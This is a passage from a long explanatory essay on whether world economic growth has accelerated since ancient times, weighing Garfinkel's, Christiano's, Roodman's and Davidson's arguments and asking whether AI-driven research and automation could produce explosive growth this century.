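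One commenter, whom Garfinkel calls Max, suggested a "pretty boring explanation" in which the hyperbolic trend is real and historians have correctly explained one large deviation from it. Chance events can coexist with a regular trend. For example, the dates when people developed electricity, industrial chemistry and computers look accidental, yet growth since the Industrial Revolution has been close to constant.

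Another commenter argued that even a well-informed observer in the year 500 could not have predicted the Industrial Revolution by extrapolating growth trends, and that Song China, early modern Japan and the Ottoman Empire were economically advanced but not on the way to an industrial revolution. Garfinkel thought a model with enough noise, such as Roodman's, could accommodate this. Christiano guessed, without checking, that if Roodman's model were started in the year 1000, its predicted date for the Industrial Revolution would have a standard deviation of 500 to 1,000 years.

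With that much uncertainty, it hardly matters that Britain industrialised before China. Christiano thought China would probably have had its own industrial revolution within a few centuries, a short time by the standards of the model. This position is consistent, but it implies that the timing of the Industrial Revolution, around 1800, is not much evidence for the theory, since a delay of 500 years would not have counted against it.

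Many explanations of Europe's lead don't depend on population size. One popular among historians is that Europe was politically divided, so its states tried different arrangements and had to copy whatever worked for their rivals. Roodman suggested that more people can mean more societies experimenting in this way, but China is a counterexample, with more people than Europe but usually one state. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1995 that before the 16th century most inventions came from experience on farms and in workshops, so the most populous country produced the most inventions. European inventors then turned to deliberate experiments, and the number of experiments no longer depended on population. On his account, Kremer's theory was right about the past but stopped applying at about the time growth took off.

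*China in the Early Modern World* concludes, however, that research has refuted nearly every attempt to find a decisive difference between the regions, including familiar claims about property rights, population and commerce. That makes it harder to identify a barrier to growth that disappeared in Britain but remained in China.

Such barriers do at least exist in some modern countries. Garfinkel estimates that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, although the two started out similar in many ways. Their difference in size is far too small to explain the gap, and institutions are the obvious cause. He suggests that every premodern state may have faced obstacles that only some countries face today.

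Kremer had allowed for this, writing that institutions may be the main reason for differences between countries and over short periods, but that population still matters in the long run as long as institutions vary independently of it. Roodman's point that economists' "technology" includes institutions supports a similar conclusion. South Korea also grew fast partly by adopting methods that richer countries had already developed, an option the first industrial country didn't have. So the two Koreas are good evidence that bad institutions can hold an economy back for decades, but they provide little evidence about whether something similar held back the whole world until 1700.

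### Earlier bursts of growth

Other places prospered before Britain, and the usual comparison is China under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279). Edwards argues that Song China began an economic revolution almost a thousand years before England did, but that this revolution was not based on science and output per person grew slowly. Garfinkel has seen claims that China produced about as much iron and steel in the year 1000 as Europe did in 1700. He also cites the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who considers early Han China (around 200 BCE to 1 CE) the most inventive society before 19th-century Britain.

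Christiano gave more weight to population. He argued that Europe and China were both growing unusually fast before 1800, faster than any earlier society could have sustained, as we would expect if growth were accelerating worldwide. The regional figures in Kremer's appendix roughly indicate how unusual this growth was.

| Region and period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
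| China, 1000–1200 | 66 to 115 | 0.28% |
| Europe, 1000–1300 | 36 to 79 | 0.26% |
| Europe, 1500–1800 | 81 to 180 | 0.27% |
| India, 1500–1800 | 105 to 190 | 0.20% |
| China, 1500–1800 | 110 to 330 | 0.37% |

By these figures, Europe grew no faster in the three centuries before industrialization than it had in the three centuries before the Black Death. Garfinkel thinks the medieval surge was partly recovery from an earlier collapse, and the numbers come from the same unreliable atlas as the rest of Kremer's data. Still, on these numbers, Europe's growth after 1500 seems remarkable mainly because it didn't end. China and India, by contrast, clearly grew faster after 1500 than at any earlier time in Kremer's figures, which start in 200 BCE for these regions. From then until 1500, India never grew by much more than 0.1% a year.

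World growth can also accelerate without any region growing much faster than some region had before. The world total would grow slowly while many regions surged at different times, then accelerate when they surged together after 1500. Christiano could fairly answer that the surges coincided because the regions were by then in closer contact, which is also the condition under which Kremer's theory works best.

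### Crops, land and energy

Garfinkel has the impression, from a history of the Chinese economy, that much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, first a fast-ripening rice from Champa (in what is now Vietnam) and later plants from the Americas. Farmers also drained marshes for rice paddies and terraced hillsides, and growing markets let regions specialise. Better machines and farming methods seem to have mattered less. He similarly attributes northwestern Europe's growth between 1500 and 1700 largely to trade and better internal markets.

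The strength of this objection to Kremer depends on what counts as an idea. A new variety of rice is nonrival, because any number of farmers can plant it. Ocean trade also relied on ideas, through inventions in shipbuilding and navigation. Terraces are different, because each one takes labour to build and feeds only the people who farm it. If most growth came from clearing land, population grew because people made more farmland, and the number of inventors had little effect.

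Garfinkel puts more weight on energy. Before people used fossil fuels on a large scale, nearly all the energy for making and moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but a water wheel could only power something right next to it. Energy use per person was very hard to raise beyond a certain level because growing more fuel or feeding more horses took land away from food. Coal removed that limit, and later inventions let people store energy and send it elsewhere.

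The energy limit could explain a ceiling on premodern growth, but Christiano pointed out that growth picked up before fossil fuels could have been responsible and that many industries sped up without them. Garfinkel agreed that coal hardly mattered for world growth until the 19th century. He thinks coal sustained a boom that had begun for other reasons and might otherwise have faded, as earlier booms had. The energy limit therefore can't explain the faster growth between 1500 and 1800, which is the best evidence for acceleration before industrialization.

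### China from 1500 to 1800

Nearly half of that growth happened in China. In Kremer's figures, the world gained 475 million people between 1500 and 1800, 220 million of them in China. China's population more than doubled in the 18th century. Christiano asked how this growth, which on its face looked like incredible acceleration, could fit with the claim that China was nowhere near industrialising.

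Garfinkel attributed the surge to crops from the Americas and to expanding markets. Potatoes and maize grow on hillsides and in poor soils that don't suit rice or wheat, so farmers could cultivate much more land. He saw few signs that innovation was speeding up. The Chinese scholar Liu Ti even estimates that industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and that income per person fell by about a quarter.

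Those estimates are uncertain. Interpolating between Kremer's figures gives China about 410 million people in 1840, roughly 2.6 times as many as in 1600. If both sets of figures are right, total output grew by 0.27% a year while population grew by 0.39%, so the population figures overstate the acceleration in output. Under Kremer's production formula, with a land share of one-third, 2.6 times as many people on the same land with the same technology would each earn about 27% less, which is almost exactly the fall Liu Ti estimates. Nearly the whole surge could therefore have taken place without any improvement in technology, and some of the improvement the formula does imply must really have been extra farmland.

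If income per person had stayed constant, as Kremer's theory assumes, the same calculation would imply that technology and farmland together raised productivity by 37%. The result therefore depends heavily on the income estimates. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, also find that Chinese income per person fell under the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644, after staying high under the Northern Song and the Ming. Population can keep growing for a long time while income per person falls if people start out well above subsistence.

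Their estimates place the start of Europe's lead over China before the Industrial Revolution. China had the highest living standards in the world under the Northern Song but had fallen behind Italy by 1300. Britain was poorer than China in about 1090 and had caught up by 1400, according to a passage quoted in *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing* (Batson 2017). By 1750 the gap between China and the leading European economies was so wide that even China's richest regions were behind.

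Kenneth Pomeranz and other historians in the "California School" date the split much later, arguing that it began only after 1800. Columbia University's *China and Europe* makes a similar case for the Lower Yangzi, one of China's richest regions, where food per person in about 1750 was roughly equal to Europe's or slightly higher, and cloth production was very close. If that is right, the break was late and sudden, which fits the phase transition view. A gap that opened over several centuries leaves more room for gradual change, at least in Europe. On either dating, the region with the larger population did not pull ahead.

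Growth still accelerates when China is excluded from the world total. The rest of the world grew by 0.20% a year between 1500 and 1800, compared with 0.08% between 1200 and 1500, a period that included the Black Death. But Garfinkel's point that crops from the Americas caused a one-off surge also applies outside China, because the crops spread to other continents too. He allows that their spread could also be seen as a product of better technology. If much of the growth after 1500 came from a single event, it is a poor guide to what would have happened next.

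Christiano accepted that China's rapid growth after 1500 looked like a blip and that an industrial revolution there wasn't close, but he didn't accept that one was unlikely. He still thought there was a good chance that China would have been innovating and growing quickly again over another 500 years. Garfinkel thought that by the early 19th century China was heading for decline because of crowding and damage to the land, as had happened after earlier surges.

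### How closely innovations follow one another

Surges in growth end because each improvement can raise output only so far. Howes applies this to anything that raises output, not only to inventions like the tractor. A government can't cut tariffs below zero, and a conqueror eventually runs out of land to conquer. Growth therefore lasts only if new improvements keep coming.

If each innovation raises output by 1%, ten innovations in a century produce growth of 0.1% a year, and 200 produce growth of 2% a year. None of the 200 has to be better than the ten. This may be why historians find it hard to say which innovation caused the Industrial Revolution.

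Howes's argument is compatible with every theory in this debate, because the theories differ about what determines the pace. Kremer says it is the number of people, Mokyr the exchange between science and practice, and Allen the price of labour.

Commenters disagreed about whether single industries improve in bursts or steadily. One thought that most industries grow quickly for a period and then level off, and that the whole economy might do the same. Christiano answered that productivity in manufacturing, farming, batteries and computer chips has risen fairly continuously for decades or longer, and that S-shaped curves are more typical of how a product spreads.

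Howes adds that an innovation's effect on total growth depends on the size of the industry it improves. A method that raises manufacturing output by 20% adds 1% to an economy that is 5% manufacturing, and 8% to one that is 40% manufacturing. A brilliant manufacturing invention in 1300, when most people farmed, would therefore have barely raised total output. As manufacturing expanded, growth would have sped up even if inventors were no more productive than before. The same effect now slows growth in rich economies, because farming and manufacturing have made what Howes calls "truly mind-blowing" advances but have become too small a part of these economies for those advances to raise total output much.

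## Growth since 1950 and whether AI could restart the acceleration

World output grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than in any earlier period on record, and it has grown more slowly since. By 2019 the world economy was almost nine times as large as in 1960. Roodman's growth exponent of 0.55 implies that it should by then have been growing about three times as fast as in 1960, at about 16% a year, but it was growing at about 3.5%.

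### The record

The table shows average annual growth. The output figures up to 2000 are Maddison's, the last output figure comes from Roodman's series, and the population figures are from the United Nations.

| Period | World output | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 1960s | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990s | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 1.2% |

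Growth has not picked up in the 2020s. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects global growth of 3.0% for 2026, down from the 3.1% it forecast in April. Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the April forecast would have been 3.4% without the conflict in the Middle East. World population now grows by about 0.9% a year, less than half the rate of the 1960s.

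Davidson explains that many economists divide world growth into population growth, catch-up by poorer countries, and growth of income per person at the frontier, the countries with the highest incomes and most advanced technology. The faster growth after 2000 came from catch-up, above all in China. Frontier income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson sees no sign that it is speeding up.

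In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus charts the growth of American total factor productivity by decade since 1890. The growth rate rose until the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The link from output to population in Kremer's feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Davidson dates the break to about 1880. After that, growth in output raised incomes instead of the number of inventors, and growth in the most advanced economies settled at a roughly constant rate.

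Scott Alexander's essay *1960* applies the same idea to the whole world. He argues that population growth had been driving technological growth, so when population growth stopped rising around 1960, the economy stopped heading toward a singularity too. His date is eighty years later than Davidson's because he looks at world totals. Death rates in poorer countries fell long before birth rates did, which kept world population growth rising until the 1960s. The rapid catch-up of Europe and Japan after the war also raised world output growth.

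Kremer's model already had people choosing smaller families once incomes rose, so economists did not invent this explanation after the trend failed. But the phase transition view explains the same record more simply. If industry just brought a new and higher growth rate, we would expect steady growth afterwards, whatever happened to births.

Breaking the loop doesn't guarantee steady growth either. If ideas get harder to find, technology keeps growing only as long as research effort does. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew 4.3% a year. Dividing that by their exponent of 3.4 gives long-run technology growth of about 1.3% a year. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as world population does now, the same division would give about 0.3%. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible this century, as well as an explosion.

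### A later date for the singularity

In his comments on Roodman's model, Davidson notes that its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%. Simple arithmetic with the formula for the years until infinity, keeping B at 0.55, shows how much that matters:

- At 7% growth, the singularity is about 26 years away. Counting from 2020, that is 2046, almost exactly Roodman's median date.
- At 3% growth, it is about 61 years away, or 2081.

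So about 35 years of the difference come from assuming that growth would jump at once to more than twice its actual rate. Even the later date is too early if B is below 0.55, and slow growth is evidence that it is. With the B of 0.43 that Roodman estimated from yearly data after 1950, an economy growing 3% a year is 78 years from its singularity.

The predicted date of the singularity has also moved later. In 1965, when growth was 5%, the formula would have given 2001. In 1995 it would have given 2054, and in 2026 it gives 2087. As long as growth stays constant, the date moves one year later every year.

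The years since Roodman's data end offer a small test of his model. Starting from 7% growth in 2019, his curve implies a world economy 77% larger by 2026, while steady growth of 3% makes it 23% larger. The model missed badly, but this doesn't refute it, because its random shocks are so large (about 10% of output in a typical year) that roughly one run in ten would fall this far short.

### How AI could close the loop again

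Raising an inventor takes about twenty years and parents who want a child, whereas anyone with money can buy the chips and electricity to run another copy of a computer program. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, extra output would again produce extra ideas. *1960* closes with the possibility that AI might revive the trend by turning money into researchers.

Davidson argues that AI could create a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, higher output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. He reasons that the old loop, with people in place of AI systems, made growth accelerate before 1880, so by default we should expect the new one to do the same. But if Garfinkel is right that there is almost no evidence of acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, the old loop may never have been strong enough to accelerate growth, and the default expectation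 loses most of its support.

Even a well-measured premodern exponent might not apply to AI. In Kremer's formula, B depends on how much land matters in production and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both factors could be larger or smaller in an economy of chips and power stations than in an economy of farms.

Another of Davidson's arguments doesn't rely on ancient data. Economists designed their standard models to explain steady modern growth, but most of these models produce explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Suppose machines can do every job, including building more machines. Each $100 of machinery produces $30 of output a year after wear and tear, and people reinvest half of it. The stock of machines and total output then both grow by 15% a year, even without new ideas. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 30%. Investment can't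 sustain this kind of growth today because there soon aren't enough people to operate the new machines.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed this literature and found the result robust. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. Robots and factories therefore matter more than the attention paid to self-improving software would suggest.

Davidson also uses history to make a much weaker claim, that 120 years of steady growth is too little to rule out another rise in the growth rate. Growth rates have risen enormously over the millennia, for reasons nobody fully understands. Garfinkel's criticism does not undermine this claim, because one or two jumps in the growth rate would support it about as well as continuous acceleration would.

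Newer models combine research and production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include feedback between different fields of research and from higher output, which pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads through tasks quickly enough, but much of the disagreement is about whether it will.

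### What could hold growth back

The usual objection is that AI won't be able to automate some tasks. Suppose AI does 90% of all work instantly and for free, but the other 10% still has to be done and takes as long as before. Output per person rises tenfold and then stops. That still leaves room for explosive growth, since output per person could grow 30% a year for almost nine years before reaching this limit.

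Nordhaus puts the question in terms of how easily information can replace everything else, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, production shifts toward computers as they get cheaper, and growth rises without limit. If it is below 1, computers become a smaller and smaller part of costs, and their progress eventually stops mattering. In his simulation, computers and other information capital improve by 10% a year, the number of workers stays constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Even with these favourable assumptions, growth takes about 70 years to go off the chart. (Wages explode too, because workers get a tiny share of a gigantic output.)

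He also checked whether consumers shift their spending toward goods that are getting cheaper. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, they tend to shift it away from those goods. Slow-improving sectors have slightly increased their share of spending, which has reduced growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology is a partial exception, with falling prices and a rising share of spending.

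Nordhaus is less worried about physical limits. He calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But computation is the most favourable example he could have chosen. Nobody has cut the energy needed to smelt steel or heat a house by nearly as much, so his argument holds only if computation can replace much of this kind of activity, which brings back the question of substitution.

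Diminishing returns to research could stop the loop at a different point. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by Davidson and his co-authors, describes two opposing effects, with research getting harder and AI getting better at it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit within reach, so its early successes are weak evidence of how it will do higher up the tree.

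The research group Epoch AI raises the related problem that running research in parallel has limits. A thousand copies of an AI researcher can try a thousand ideas at once, but they can't start an experiment that depends on the result of one still running. Standard models of the loop treat more researchers and faster researchers as nearly the same thing.

In 2021 Davidson also listed the objection that no part of the economy was growing explosively. That is now harder to maintain, because World Commerce Review reports that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown by more than 200% a year. But the theory requires the growth to finance itself, and AI companies still pay for much of it with investors' money instead of revenue.

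### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year, and looked for them in American data. He wrote a draft in 2017 and published the final version in 2021. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates his work every month, keeping three of his signs and adding others. The table compares the results in his 2017 draft with the lab's ratings of 1 July 2026.

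| Sign | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | ambiguous | dropped, too hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, but about 100 years from a singularity | strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | no | dropped, could point either way |
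| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | yes, but more than 100 years from a singularity | mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics are missing productivity gains | no | dropped for now, no regular data |

If computers were improving much faster than official statistics record, the industries that buy them would show unexplained gains in measured productivity. Nordhaus found no broad pattern of that kind.

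His estimate of 100 years is rough, and he calls the exercise behind it primitive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, so he extended that trend in a straight line and reached 80% around 2100. If the theory is right, this method will tend to give a date that is too late, because a straight line leaves out the acceleration that defines a singularity.

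Stanford dropped the ratio of capital to output because it disagrees with Nordhaus about which way the ratio should move. Capital may pile up before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio at first. But once machines drive growth, each unit of capital should produce more and more, so the ratio should fall. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore only weak evidence against a singularity.

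The lab tracks twelve indicators and rates two as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild evidence, six as neutral and none as evidence against it. Overall, the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." The neutral indicators include output, total factor productivity and output per hour of work, which are the ones that would have to change in a growth explosion.

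The positive ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because even a strong one doesn't show that anything changed recently. To rate an indicator, the lab estimates how it behaved up to 2019, holds its level at the 2010 value, and simulates how far it might have moved by chance. A reading in the top 20% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5% as strong. Any indicator that has risen steadily since 2010 will therefore eventually be rated strong. Both of the strong indicators (capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in private capital) continue upward trends that began before modern AI. The lab chose the 2010 baseline on purpose, because it counts a persistent trend as evidence.

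The Stanford Digital Economy Lab did change one rating in its tracker in 2026, moving real interest rates from neutral to mild by July. Interest rates can react before growth does because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. However, government borrowing and inflation risk also affect interest rates, and the move from neutral to mild is small.

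### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, reads the data less cautiously. In February 2026 he argued that a productivity take-off had begun, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. American productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson explains this as a J-curve, in which firms adopting a new technology first spend years and money on training and reorganisation that produce nothing measurable, and the gains arrive later.

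Five months after that article, his own lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth. Both can be right, since one good year is well within the normal range. Even if the faster growth lasts, the increase would be about a percentage point. The information technology boom of the late 1990s brought a similar improvement, which faded within a decade.

AI had probably not yet had a large effect on output in 2025. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of American working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made people 20% more productive in those hours, total output would rise by only about 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that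 AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Investors expect much more from AI. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits rise to match. Wachter and Wachter's model can explain that spending only with a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. This figure reflects what the firms expect, and investors have overestimated new technologies before.

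### Is AI research feeding on itself yet?

If AI restarts the acceleration, the effect may show up in AI research long before it shows up in world output. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI already speeds up the development of still better AI. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster even if the number of researchers and computing power stay fixed.

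Their main calculation covers one pass through the loop. They measure algorithms by efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks.

1. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. Higher scores make AI more useful in research, which raises research effort by some unknown amount.
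3. A 1% rise in research effort eventually brings about 1% better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from the fact that both have roughly tripled each year.

The loop sustains itself only if 0.065 points lead to at least 1% more research effort in the second step, or about 15% more for each full point.

They then estimate what AI has contributed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach it.

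Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it is the engineers' own estimate and covers only part of what research requires. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new point has probably been growing.

The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several figures for that. Repeating their calculation with each one, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives the following:

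| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The engineers' 9% would be enough with the highest figure, which one researcher proposed in 2026 for the whole process of building a model, but the lower survey results would not. So the finding that the loop is too weak holds for most combinations of the estimates, but not all. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems. In a note on the METR (2026) website, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

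These numbers come entirely from the recent history of AI, so they don't depend on whether growth has been accelerating since the Neolithic.

A shortage of computing power could still stop a feedback loop that is strong enough in theory. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in algorithms help only in larger models, so progress might stall if companies stopped building bigger data centres. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Automated researchers would need to run experiments too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

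An acceleration might also be short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Further progress would then depend on people improving the other process.

If its gains don't spill over into the rest of the economy, AI research could accelerate sharply while world output keeps growing at about 3% a year. AI can practise on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement in these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than in the broad abilities that most jobs require. Spillovers are possible, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn new jobs from a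 few examples.

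## How forecasters weigh the history

Some forecasters start with growth estimates going back to 10,000 BCE when they predict what AI will do to world growth. They use the estimates to date the next acceleration, to set a starting probability that one will happen, and to answer the objection that very fast growth would be unprecedented. Garfinkel's criticism removes most of the support for the dates and weakens the starting probability, but it barely affects their answer to the objection.

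### Dating the next acceleration

Davidson points out that in Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a third, to 30%, seems only decades away. But taken literally, the pattern has already failed, because if each tenfold rise took one-thirteenth as long as the one before, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.

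Roodman's fitted model is a more careful version of the same extrapolation, and gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043. Davidson discounts that date for reasons unrelated to the quality of ancient data. One is that the model starts from growth of 7% in 2020, when the richest economies were growing at about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 doublings lead to 24%. The model therefore assumes that half the doublings needed for explosive growth have already happened, and these are the slower half because each doubling takes less time than the last.

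When Davidson set the model's starting growth rate to 3.5%, the world average over the previous twenty years, it reached 30% growth around 2075. With a starting rate of 2%, it reached 30% in 2110 or later. He doesn't claim that these versions are better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow.

He also objects to using the model to predict when AI will transform the economy. Some people had argued that the long-run trend implies 30% growth soon, that only AI could plausibly cause it, and that such AI must therefore be close. But the model assumes that higher output leads to a larger population, a link that broke around 1880. Until advanced AI restores that link in a new form, the model doesn't apply, so it can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive. Davidson concludes that the model is useful for showing that growth could accelerate dramatically, but is otherwise not very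 informative.

Christiano once offered dates too, in *Hyperbolic growth*, a post he wrote before his exchange with Garfinkel. He listed how long each doubling of world output had taken over the last two thousand years: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20. He thought that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing", and expected the world economy to be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years. In his illustrative path, output doubles in the ten years to 2035, then in five years, then in two. He had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A 2025 start now looks very unlikely, because doubling output by 2035 requires average growth of 7% a year, more than twice the current rate.

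One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the recent record, noting that output had doubled three times since 1965 while the growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. Apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had always brought faster growth before, so the growth rate may already have peaked. This is a serious objection to Christiano's argument because he counts by doublings. In 2020 he still defended the post's scenario as the single most likely one, but agreed that any specific path was improbable.

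He had also argued that someone living in 10,000 BCE, with the economy doubling every 4,000 years, could have dated the Industrial Revolution fairly well by guessing that it was "a few doublings" away. But two doublings at that pace lead to 2000 BCE and five lead to 10,000 CE, so the guess looks accurate mainly to people who already know the date.

### The chance of one more jump

Garfinkel's own starting probability is higher than his criticism might suggest. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he says that someone fully convinced by the step model should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though the exact figure depends on their prior.

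He gives no calculation, but Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, leads to a similar answer. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Both past eras ended in a jump, so the rule gives a 3/4 chance that the present era will too. Counting only the Industrial Revolution lowers the chance to 2/3.

However, Garfinkel's figure is compatible with almost any view about the next few decades, because it would also cover a jump in the year 9000 or a jump to 10% growth. For the next century alone, the probability ranges from less than 1% to about 25%, depending on whether one counts by years or by doublings of output.

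Forecasters call this kind of estimate an outside view. It uses the statistics of past cases and sets aside the details of the present one. Roodman cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work suggests that including such estimates improves forecasts, at least over short periods. But the method doesn't determine which past cases to use. Roodman adds that both the hyperbola and the series of steps are arguably outside views, and that one could even base an outside view on the growth of bacteria.

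Garfinkel accepts the general point, but the hyperbola doesn't change his expectations much. He argues that if any quantity has recently started growing much faster, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits it acceptably. He suspects that extrapolating such curves usually gives bad predictions, because more often the quantity has just entered a new phase of growth.

A simple calculation shows how doubts about premodern data affect a forecast. Suppose another large acceleration this century is 90% likely if growth has accelerated continuously, but 25% likely if it sped up in a single past step. Someone who finds the two accounts equally plausible should forecast about a 58% chance. If Garfinkel's criticism persuades them that continuous acceleration has only a 20% chance of being right, their forecast falls to 38%. These inputs are invented, but any similar numbers would also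 produce a substantial drop to a probability still far from zero.

Roodman needs even less agreement than that. He argues that giving his model even a tiny weight makes extreme outcomes much more likely than in a conventional forecast alone. If a conventional forecast treats 30% growth by 2043 as practically impossible and Roodman's model gives it a 50% chance, then weighting the two at 98% and 2% gives a 1% chance. The probability of extreme growth then depends almost entirely on the weight given to his model, which he and Garfinkel disagree about.

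Roodman also notes that the combined forecast has an infinite expected value for future output, since even a small share of infinity is infinite. This is less helpful, because the expected value would be infinite whether the model's weight was 50% or one in a billion, and infinite output is the one prediction of the model that must be wrong.

Davidson gives some weight to both steady modern growth and the long acceleration. He relies more on the long acceleration for forecasts further ahead, because it draws on a longer series of data. Garfinkel's criticism weakens this reasoning, since a longer series adds little evidence if its early part is guesswork. Davidson can still make the weaker claim, which he calls the "ignorance story", that steady modern growth can't rule out another rise in growth.

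After considering growth theory and the main objections, Davidson judges explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and stagnation highly plausible. He wrote the report partly to check estimates by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She put the chance that AI would raise world growth to 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson found no good economic reason to dismiss explosive growth this century, which is a much weaker claim than endorsing her numbers.

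### The charge that fast growth is unprecedented

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in his "most important century" essays that the 21st century could be the most important in history, largely because AI may bring about explosive growth. A sceptic might object that growth in rich countries has been steady for 150 years, so anyone who predicts an explosion must meet a very high burden of proof. Karnofsky answered this objection by citing the long acceleration as evidence that steady growth is not the normal state of the world.

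In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers what would happen to his case if better data showed that the past was a series of separate growth modes. He still thinks that the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration, and is far from confident of it. His answer differs for each way he uses the history:

- The extrapolation to infinite output this century would have to go. He guesses that a replacement based on Hanson's growth modes would still show a good chance of explosive growth.
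- The argument from growth theory would stand, because it concerns what happens when machines can do people's work. It would lose the support of a past that seemed to behave the same way.
- His reply about the burden of proof would still work, though a little less well, because separate growth modes also show that growth rates can rise enormously.

He concludes that his claims would "still look about right", with somewhat weaker arguments for them. That seems fair for the theory and the burden of proof, but it is too generous to the extrapolation. Karnofsky himself says there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow a pattern, and Hanson's forecasts vary widely with the version of his model.

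Christiano uses the history in much the same way. In his exchange with Garfinkel, he summed up its implications for an explosion as "maybe, maybe not", and said that changing his mind on every point they disputed would not alter this. He still thinks this conclusion matters because many people assume, often without noticing, that the future will resemble the recent past. It also leads him to dismiss the argument that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't. He judges whether an acceleration is coming mostly by looking at what is happening in technology.

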